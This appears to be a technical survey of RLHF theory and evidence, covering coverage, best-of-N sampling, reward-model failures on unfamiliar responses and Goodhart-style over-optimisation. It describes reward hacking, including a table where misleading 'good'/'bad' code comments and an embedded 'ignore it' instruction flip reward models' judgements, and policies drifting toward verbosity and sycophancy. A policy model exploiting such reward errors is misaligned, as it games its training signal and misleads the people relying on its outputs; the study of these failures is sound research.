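| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO divergence | HyPO divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 nats | 27.1 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 nats | 49.0 nats |

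These summaries had at most 53 tokens, yet DPO moved the policy much further than best-of-N could with any practical number of samples. HyPO substantially reduced the drift, but its win rate remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better, which their coverage theory doesn't account for.

Poor coverage of individual responses matters less when responses share features. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, Song and colleagues ran DPO and an online method on comparisons of only 50 of the responses. Both methods still raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. When the researchers removed the shared features and used 500 unrelated responses, DPO moved probability towards unlabelled responses without evidence that they were good.

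### When more samples make best-of-N worse

Best-of-N shows the trade-off between search and error. It never makes a response more than $N$ times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is at most $N$, and by the inequality above its average reward error is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. A larger $N$ makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the reward model overrates.

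For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall from the target by $C/N + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to constants and logarithms. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two terms are as follows.

| Samples | Risk of missing good responses | Risk from reward errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
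| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues also construct problems where performance does deteriorate in this way. Even with the best $N$, the shortfall of best-of-N can shrink only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the limit for the best possible method shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

Best-of-N does better if the largest ratio $C_\infty$ is also small. The first term then becomes $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, which falls much faster than $C/N$. With $C_\infty = 10$, 50 samples reduce the sum to about 0.08. In general, a well-chosen $N$ comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. But developers rarely know the right $N$ in advance, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

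Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule that they call inference-time pessimism. It draws $N$ responses and gives each a weight of

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the average weight is 1. The rule then accepts responses at random with probabilities proportional to their weights and returns the first one accepted. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no weight can exceed 11, while the exponential weights of the KL-regularised optimum can differ by a factor of 22,000. A response with a wrongly inflated score therefore has limited influence, even if $N$ is huge. With the right $\beta$, the shortfall is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is the best possible, and its guarantee does not worsen as $N$ grows.

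Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K, choosing the answer that a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored highest (best-of-N) reduced accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic rule changed it by less than 1%. With the stronger ArmoRM, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. The possible answers were the same with both reward models, so the size of the output space can't explain why best-of-N reduced accuracy with one and improved it with the other.

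Many differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because the researchers chose its best $\beta$ but fixed $N$ for best-of-N. They suspect that the methods performed similarly because these tasks have right-or-wrong answers. For such tasks, the two coverage coefficients are equal, as in the example of good responses with total probability $p$, and best-of-N is close to optimal.

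### Labels and samples as separate costs

Poor coverage could make training need more human labels, more computation or both. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures these requirements separately by counting how many responses a method needs people to score and how many it samples from the model. The paper studies policies of the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi/\beta}$, where rewards are linear in $d$ features.

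An earlier algorithm looks for informative responses and needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ scores to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, regardless of coverage. However, nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow with the coverage coefficient. In their worst case, one hidden response earns a high reward, and a method has to sample until that response appears, try exponentially many directions in feature space, or get scores for a constant fraction of all possible responses.

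Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, first draws many pairs from the reference policy and requests scores only when a pair differs in a way earlier pairs did not cover. The number of scored pairs stays below a limit that depends on $d$, however many pairs the algorithm draws. It then fits a reward model and explores further, ignoring the estimated reward wherever the features are still too uncertain. The number of scores grows as $d^2$, and the number of samples also grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. Neither depends on the number of possible responses.

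The KL penalty also limits the coverage coefficient. If the rewards of any two responses differ by at most $R$, the ideal policy can't multiply any probability by more than $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$, this limit is about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 485 million when $\beta$ is 0.05. A strong penalty keeps the search feasible by keeping the ideal policy closer to the pretrained model, but that policy also earns less reward.

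Common methods don't fully separate the amount of computation they need from the amount of feedback. An online version of DPO that requests feedback on its own samples may need as many scores as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and $e^{R/\beta}$. If people provide that feedback, finding rare good responses takes their time as well as computation. A reward model saves that time by scoring samples automatically, but it may score them wrongly.

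### Whether longer responses ruin coverage

These results help only if pretraining produces good coverage. It may not, because small errors compound over a long response. If a model gives each of 500 tokens a probability 10% lower than it should, the probability of the whole response is about $10^{23}$ times too low.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this with a coverage profile, the fraction of responses in the training distribution $\pi_D$ that the model $\hat\pi$ makes at least $N$ times too rare:

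$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \mathbb{P}_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)} \ge N\right]$$

"The Coverage Principle" proves that a small coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed when it can recognise correct answers. The coverage profile is the probability that an answer drawn from the data distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can be very large even when coverage is good. Suppose that an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand never appears in the training data, and the model gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only one case in a thousand.

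KL divergence for whole sequences can grow in proportion to their length, so a simple bound based on it implies that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. Chen and colleagues show that this bound is too pessimistic, because maximum-likelihood training can improve coverage faster than it reduces the divergence, without the same dependence on length. When they trained models to find paths through graphs, the final KL divergence rose linearly with sequence length while the coverage profile stayed about the same. In another run, coverage got worse during training even as the divergence kept falling.

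This weakens the argument that long responses must be harder to reach. But the theory assumes that the model class can represent the training distribution exactly and that the training text contains good solutions to the task at a reasonable rate. If only 10% of relevant text is correct, the bound on the failure rate is ten times larger. Graph problems are also far simpler than open-ended writing.

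### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If training only reweights what a model already writes, it should make the model more reliable without letting it solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

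The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew to tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, one trained model began nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind. In a separate analysis, average accuracy rose during training while pass@256 declined.

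A model can guess the right answer to a math problem, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so the base model's rare successes were mostly not lucky guesses.

Two hypothetical problems show how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 95% and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%. But in 128 attempts the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@128 is about 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

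With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.1$, ideal reweighting would raise the chance of solving the second problem from 2% to 99.8%. The loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found must therefore come from how training works in practice, for instance from reinforcing common successes before rare ones turn up. They also found that models trained with six different reinforcement-learning algorithms all scored well below the base model's pass@256 when given a single attempt.

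*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side. A curriculum, which orders training problems by difficulty, could extend the range of problems a model can solve because each round of training changes what the policy samples next. Suppose a solution takes six steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, too rarely for training on that problem alone to make progress. If the model first practises each step separately on easier problems until it succeeds 90% of the time, it will solve the original problem in 53% of attempts.

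Foster and colleagues prove that, under stronger assumptions about the policy, exploring step by step replaces the coverage of whole responses with the coverage of single tokens, which can be exponentially better. Prolonged training could have a similar effect if successes on moderately hard problems make harder ones reachable. Yue and colleagues recommend further scaling and interaction over several turns, so their results describe the training methods they tested rather than a permanent limit.

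The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. In the six-step example, the base model's chance of success in 128 attempts is about 0.01%, so a pass@128 test would show a new ability. Yet the base model could already perform every step and gave the full solution some probability. No practical number of samples can distinguish a response that a model can't give from one that it gives once in a billion attempts.

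Training on a stronger model's answers avoids the sampling problem, and Yue and colleagues found that it widened the range of problems a model could solve. The written demonstrations in RLHF can have the same effect by showing the model good responses it would rarely have produced on its own.

All of these pass@k tests use answers that a program can check, so one correct answer among 128 counts as a success. Preference training has no such checker, so the reward model has to score the good response above the other 127.

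## Where reward models fail on responses unlike their training data

A reward model that has to pick the best of 128 answers will score many responses unlike any that people have labelled. Developers usually judge the model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are human judgements kept out of its training data. These come from the same labellers and cover the same kinds of response as the training data, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence about unusual responses. Chaudhari and colleagues expect the model to score unusual responses wrongly because there are so few labels. More direct tests show when these errors occur, and some of the errors have little to do with the number of possible outputs.

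### What benchmark accuracy predicts

*RewardBench* (2024) gave developers a common test, made of pairs of responses about chat, reasoning and safety in which one response is known to be better. Once leading models scored 95% or more, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of the prompts are previously unseen questions from real chatbot users. In most domains the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

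Models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark, partly because they must rank the good response above all three bad ones. A model that ranks each pair correctly 95% of the time, independently, does this only 86% of the time. The best model in Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1%. It scores 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic, but only 66.3% at checking whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark to compare AI judges.

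These benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

A reward model's benchmark score only loosely predicts how good a policy PPO will produce with it. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy separately with each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's results over nine tasks. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped, usually because they were built from a different model than the policy was, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and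 colleagues kept only the best checkpoint from each configuration, so their results don't show how much damage further training would have done.

RewardBench, the older benchmark, had a similar problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance after RLHF. Best-of-16 sampling chooses among responses that the original policy already gives, and its KL divergence from that policy is at most about 1.8 nats. PPO can move the policy much further, to responses that no benchmark contains.

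### Edits that reverse the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on unfamiliar responses by editing familiar ones. It edits the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, and covers ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of three of these models before and after six of the edits. The 70B model takes both responses as input and picks one, while the other two score each response separately.

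| Edit | 3B model | 27B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks around each text | 92% → 92% | 79% → 77% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt and both responses | 90% → 76% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Good response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 92% → 64% | 79% → 64% | 95% → 81% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 93% → 80% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
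| Comment "bad" after every line of both programs | 96% → 90% | 80% → 60% | 99% → 99% |
| Comment "bad" in the correct program, "good" in the wrong one | 96% → 10% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

The starting accuracy varies because the edits apply to different parts of the benchmark. Misleading comments pushed all three models below the 50% expected from random choice. The trick is crude, but a policy can also write misleading comments, and training would reinforce them if they raised the score.

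Formatting offers a more specific explanation for the mathematics result. In RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore score well by recognising the box, the same problem as in the earlier example of sources and length. A benchmark with the same flaw as the training data will not reveal that the model relies on such a shortcut.

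Some of these drops may overstate the problem. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning. Other edits, such as encoding the prompt in a cipher, are very unnatural. But the researchers did not tailor the edits to any particular reward model, and they expect that edits designed to fool a specific model would cause larger drops.

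Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust reward model. For each labelled response $y$ with score $s$, they generated a paraphrase $\tilde y$ and minimised

$$\big(\hat r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The second term penalises the model for scoring two wordings of an answer differently. On difficult chat questions, the edits lowered accuracy by an average of 16.6 points without this term and 8.7 points with it. The term also helped with edits quite unlike paraphrases, though accuracy on the unedited questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. The improvement required no new human judgements, only a training penalty for changing the score when the wording changed. This suggests that much of the brittleness came from gaps in the training data and not from bad labels.

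### Every possible one-token answer

Researchers can easily score every one-token response, although they cannot score all $10^{2253}$ possible 500-token responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever, in one word, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

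The reward models ranked tokens very differently, even models from the same developer. They overrated common tokens, judging by votes on a website where people choose which of two things they prefer. The 2B model ranked words for love and wonder at the top and "pathologist" near the bottom, with a score about as low as those of "killers" and "massacres".

The models also gave low scores to words for some groups of people, including Black people, Jews and gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible. If these words appear mostly in hostile responses that labellers reject, a reward model can learn to penalise the words instead of the hostility. Comparisons in which harmless responses mention the same groups would separate the words from the hostility.

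These results show that a reward model can misjudge responses even when there are few enough to score every one. Most of the tokens are fragments of words or code that a chatbot would never give as an answer, so preference datasets contain little evidence about them. The test is also far from ordinary use, and people reasonably disagree about what the greatest thing ever is, so differences in ranking are not necessarily all errors. However, Christian and colleagues found similar biases when they searched automatically for longer responses with extreme scores.

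### The same labels with different random seeds

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that labels do not fully determine the reward. The researchers trained reward models on the same labels and varied only the random seeds. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The pretraining seed determined the initial weights and which sample of a large text collection the model saw.

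The first task was to summarise forum posts, and the second was to continue a helpful dialogue. Both used human comparisons as labels. The third was to write news summaries supported by the source article, and its reward model was trained on a separate dataset labelled for whether one text supports another.

On held-out data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. The 3B models averaged 71.4% on forum summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). This usual test therefore gave developers no reason to choose one model over another. The models could still have disagreed on many individual pairs, since two models that are each right 71.4% of the time can disagree on up to 57% of them.

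Eisenstein and colleagues then had each reward model pick the best of several summaries from the same policy. With two summaries to choose from, 3B models from different pretraining runs picked the same one 78% of the time. With 64, they did so 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models from the same pretraining run.

Reward models can choose different summaries without harm if the summaries are equally good, so the scores are more informative than the choices. The table shows how much the average score rose when a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries instead of one at random. The last two columns show how much of that gain remained when other reward models of the same size scored the chosen summaries.

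| Size of reward model | Gain according to the model that chose | Share confirmed by models with the same pretraining | Share confirmed by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 94% | 80% |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 92% | 74% |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 89% | 76% |

Roughly a quarter of the larger models' apparent gain disappeared when a model with different pretraining did the scoring. Some shrinkage is inevitable after picking the maximum of any noisy score, as the next section explains. But on forum summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses also became less correlated as reinforcement learning changed the policy. The correlation fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining.

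Since the labels, the architecture and the training method were the same, nothing in the comparisons can explain why one reward model scored a response highly and another did not. In the example of sources and length, this would be like the seed deciding how the total weight of 2 is divided between the two features. The disagreement also puts a lower limit on the error, even if nobody knows the true reward $r^*$:

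$$|\hat r_1-\hat r_2| \;\le\; |\hat r_1-r^*|+|\hat r_2-r^*|$$

If two reward models on the same scale give a response scores that differ by 1, at least one of them is wrong by 0.5 or more. Agreement doesn't show that the models are accurate, because they may all be wrong.

### What averaging repairs

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair to make the models' scores comparable.

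In one experiment on forum summaries, 3B reward models chose the best of 64 samples, and a larger reward model served as the judge. With a single reward model, the chosen summaries beat those of the original policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90.0%.

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, which moved the policy further. For dialogue, the larger judge gave the trained policies these average scores:

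| KL penalty weight | One 220M model | Five 220M models, same pretraining | Five 220M models, different pretraining | One 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 |

As the penalty became weaker, the policy trained with the single small reward model gave much worse responses. Using an ensemble of five small models with different pretraining delayed the decline, but the ensemble still did worse at a penalty of 0.025 than at 0.05. The 3B model did better than the ensemble at every setting, although it is less than three times the ensemble's total size. Its score also fell slightly, to 2.25, when the researchers reduced the penalty to 0.01.

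The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead judged the responses with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, they found more cases where further training made the responses worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all five members of an ensemble shared. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training with the ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses did. Summaries of forum posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original posts. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data all the members can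 extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Missing coverage and mistaken labels

Errors like these can have two quite different causes, which the argument from the size of the output space tends to merge. Let $r_{\text{lab}}$ be the reward that a model would learn from unlimited comparisons of every kind of response, if people kept judging as they do now. The error of a reward model then splits into

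$$\hat r-r^* = (\hat r-r_{\text{lab}})+(r_{\text{lab}}-r^*)$$

Part of a reward model's error comes from having too few comparisons, or the wrong kind. The rest comes from the labels themselves, for instance because people choose a long or flattering answer over a more accurate one. More comparisons can remove the first part, but they only make the model reproduce the errors in the labels more faithfully.

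Suppose people choose a padded answer over a concise version 60% of the time, although the padding adds nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the padded answer's reward is then higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of padding by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. If the reference policy pads 10% of its answers, the ideal policy pads 86% of them. This result would be the same if a million more comparisons confirmed the 60%, or if the model could give only these two answers.

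Response length has been a common problem since early work on RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) investigated how closely the two are linked, and Eisenstein et al. cite it when discussing the longer summaries in their own experiment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) still lists verbosity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the typical faults of models trained on preferences. Longer answers are sometimes better, though, so a reward model that scores them higher isn't always wrong.

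The errors in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles had different sources. People did not choose answers with lists more often than others, so a simple preference for lists in the labels cannot explain why the trained policies wrote so many. The reward models probably extrapolated from something that lists had in common with preferred answers. For forum summaries, people chose slightly longer responses, but training lengthened the summaries far beyond any that people had compared. The labels could therefore have taught the reward models to favor longer summaries, while the lack of comparisons at greater lengths let the error grow.

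The news summaries differ from these cases because the reward model accurately predicted what its labels measured. A vague summary with no numbers is less likely to contradict the article. But the labels did not cover whether a summary was informative, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

New human comparisons of the trained policy's responses can help separate the two parts of the error. If people reject the long lists, the new labels will correct the reward model. If people still choose them but a more careful check finds them worse, the fault is in the human judgements. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons cannot detect this second fault, because a reward model is marked correct when it repeats the labellers' mistakes. RewardBench 2 can detect some of it because it uses programs to check whether responses follow precise instructions, and researchers verified its mathematics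 answers by hand.

Wang and colleagues group both causes under the proxy compression hypothesis. On this view, a reward model compresses many human values into one score, so good and bad responses can receive the same score, and optimisation finds the bad ones. The hypothesis is useful for describing the symptoms, but it does not indicate which remedy will work. Developers can collect more comparisons if the reward model lacks them, but they need better judgements if labellers can't tell a sound argument from a fabricated one. Replacing people with an AI judge makes comparisons cheaper, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots.

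### What larger models and more comparisons improve

Reward models keep getting better at judging new responses, although their training data covers a negligible share of the possible ones. This is the strongest evidence against the argument from size. The two Skywork models in the table below are the same size and come from the same Llama 3.1 family, but the newer one was trained on far more comparisons. Malik and colleagues trained the other two models. All figures are accuracy on RewardBench 2, except the one for ties, which also depends on the gaps between the scores a model gives. The ties domain tests whether a model scores every correct answer to a question such as "Name a colour of the rainbow" above every wrong one.

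| Domain | Older Skywork, 8B | Newer Skywork, 8B | Malik and colleagues, 8B | Malik and colleagues, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.9 | 84.6 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 66.3 | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 62.8 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 93.3 | 96.7 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Staying on topic | 96.2 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 86.5 |
| Ties | 74.1 | 81.2 | 76.4 | 88.3 |
| Average | 73.1 | 84.1 | 72.8 | 76.1 |

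The newer Skywork model improved in every domain, by 11 points on average and by nearly 24 on precise instructions. Uncurated pairs had not helped the Skywork researchers, so the improvement may come more from which comparisons they kept than from how many they had.

Size had a more uneven effect. The 70B model was better on factuality, mathematics and ties, but no better on safety and worse on precise instructions and staying on topic. The two models may have had different training settings, so small differences mean little. In mathematics, 7B reward models built on Qwen 2.5 beat 70B ones built on Llama, probably because Qwen was already strong at mathematics. What a reward model learned in pretraining can therefore matter more than its size.

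Malik and colleagues found that Skywork's older dataset of comparisons helped most with safety and staying on topic, while comparisons from another project, Tulu, helped most with factuality. Combining the two raised the average score for every base model they tried. We would expect this if each dataset varies some relevant features but not others.

Robustness improved less reliably with size. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 3B model lost 14 points from paraphrasing, the 27B model lost 15 and the 70B model lost 10. These models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison is rough. Eisenstein and colleagues controlled for such differences and found that larger reward models were more accurate on held-out comparisons and withstood more optimisation. However, the share of their gains confirmed by models with different pretraining was no larger.

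If a few features determine most preferences, much smaller datasets could be enough to train a reward model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SparseRM* with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They picked the 256 features whose activity differed most often between preferred and rejected responses. They then trained a small network, with about 130,000 parameters, to score responses from these features alone, keeping the language model frozen.

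With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, this small network was more accurate on truthfulness than four reward models that had 39 million to 108 million trainable parameters and used the same data. It also beat most of them on two safety datasets, and it worked as a filter for removing doubtful pairs from new data that the policy had generated. This suggests that some preferences have an effective dimension of a few hundred at most. But each of the three tasks covered one fairly narrow kind of judgement, and the competing reward models had far fewer examples than developers normally use. SparseRM was also never used as the score that a policy was trained to maximise.

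## Why optimising a learned reward selects for its errors

When a policy or sampling method picks the response with the highest learned reward, that response is usually better than average, but the reward model also tends to overrate it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Further optimisation may bring smaller gains or may lower the true reward, depending on how the reward model's errors are distributed.

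### Independent errors with a normal distribution

Suppose that the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error $\eta$:

$$\hat r = r^* + \eta$$

Among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, let both terms be normally distributed with mean zero and variances $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2$ and $\sigma_{\text{error}}^2$. Since the error is independent, the covariance of $\hat r$ and $r^*$ is just $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2$. The standard formula for predicting one normal variable from another then gives

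$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r = s] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}\; s$$

On average, only this share of a high score is real, and the rest is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula and calls the effect regressional Goodhart, a name from an earlier classification by Manheim and Garrabrant.

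If the two variances are equal, half of a score is error on average. The table shows the expected true reward of the best of $N$ samples, in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Samples | KL divergence | Gain with a perfect reward model | Gain when half of each score is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 128 | 3.9 nats | 2.59 | 1.83 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 nats | 3.25 | 2.30 |
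| 8,192 | 8.0 nats | 3.80 | 2.69 |

Each eightfold increase in samples adds less true reward than the one before, but the true reward never falls. The reward model in the last column is not unusually bad. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs to over-optimisation. If $c$ is the correlation between learned and true rewards, the model ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(c)/\pi$. When the error and the true reward have equal variances, $c$ is 0.71 and the accuracy is 75%.

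Developers could correct for this kind of error by multiplying every score by the share of it that is real. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends such a Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme values towards typical ones. The correction makes the predicted reward accurate but does not change the ranking of responses, so best-of-N still picks the same one. It would change the choice only if some scores were known to be less reliable than others.

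### The square-root limit

The gains in the table are close to a limit that no method of optimisation can exceed. It follows from the solution of the RLHF objective in the first section. For any policy $\pi$ with a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference policy, and any $\beta > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta K \;\le\; \beta \log Z, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

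If $r$ is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then $Z = e^{\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;\le\; \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

At 8.0 nats, best-of-8,192 can gain at most 4.0 standard deviations, and it actually gains 3.8. The ideal KL-regularised policy reaches the limit exactly because exponential weighting shifts a normal distribution without changing its shape.

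*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound on reward gain for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The bound holds for every training algorithm and does not depend on the number of possible responses. Doubling the gain it allows takes four times the divergence from the reference policy.

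Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a second limit that depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward and is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Comparisons reveal nothing about unlabelled responses, so the best available strategy is to pick a good one from the relevant labelled responses. There are at most $2M$ labelled responses in total, and the gain in true reward is at most

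$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the second limit is about 3.6 standard deviations. A policy gains nothing from moving more than about 6.4 nats from the reference policy, because the labels contain no further information about which responses are good. Doubling the comparisons raises the limit to 3.8 standard deviations. This model is pessimistic because it assumes no generalisation from labelled to unlabelled responses, yet the total number of possible responses still does not affect the limit.

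In the analysis so far, the true reward only levels off. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that if regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the true reward would always rise along with the learned reward. In their experiments it eventually fell, so either the errors were distributed differently than assumed or another mechanism was involved.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The proof of the square-root limit fails if $Z$ is infinite, which happens when very high rewards are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

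$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\mathbb{P}(\eta > t) = \infty \quad \text{for all } a>0$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs policies that make a few extremely high-scoring responses slightly more common and barely change the probabilities of the rest.

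For example, suppose that the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Errors above a million then have a probability of $10^{-18}$ under the reference policy. A policy that raises this to $10^{-5}$ increases the average score by about 10 or more, yet its KL divergence is only

$$10^{-5} \times \log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.0003 \text{ nats}$$

With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would take at least 50 nats. The other 99.999% of the policy's responses are unchanged, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

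The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. A response with a probability of $10^{-18}$ will almost certainly not appear in any practical number of samples. Kwa and colleagues also note that the KL penalty does not favour these policies over others, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They find a similar effect when selection uses a threshold instead of a KL penalty. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If we keep only responses with a learned reward above $t$, their average true reward falls back towards the average before selection as $t$ grows. This happens because a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error, which is unrelated to the response's quality. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and true reward has no upper limit, the average true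 reward of the selected responses grows without limit.

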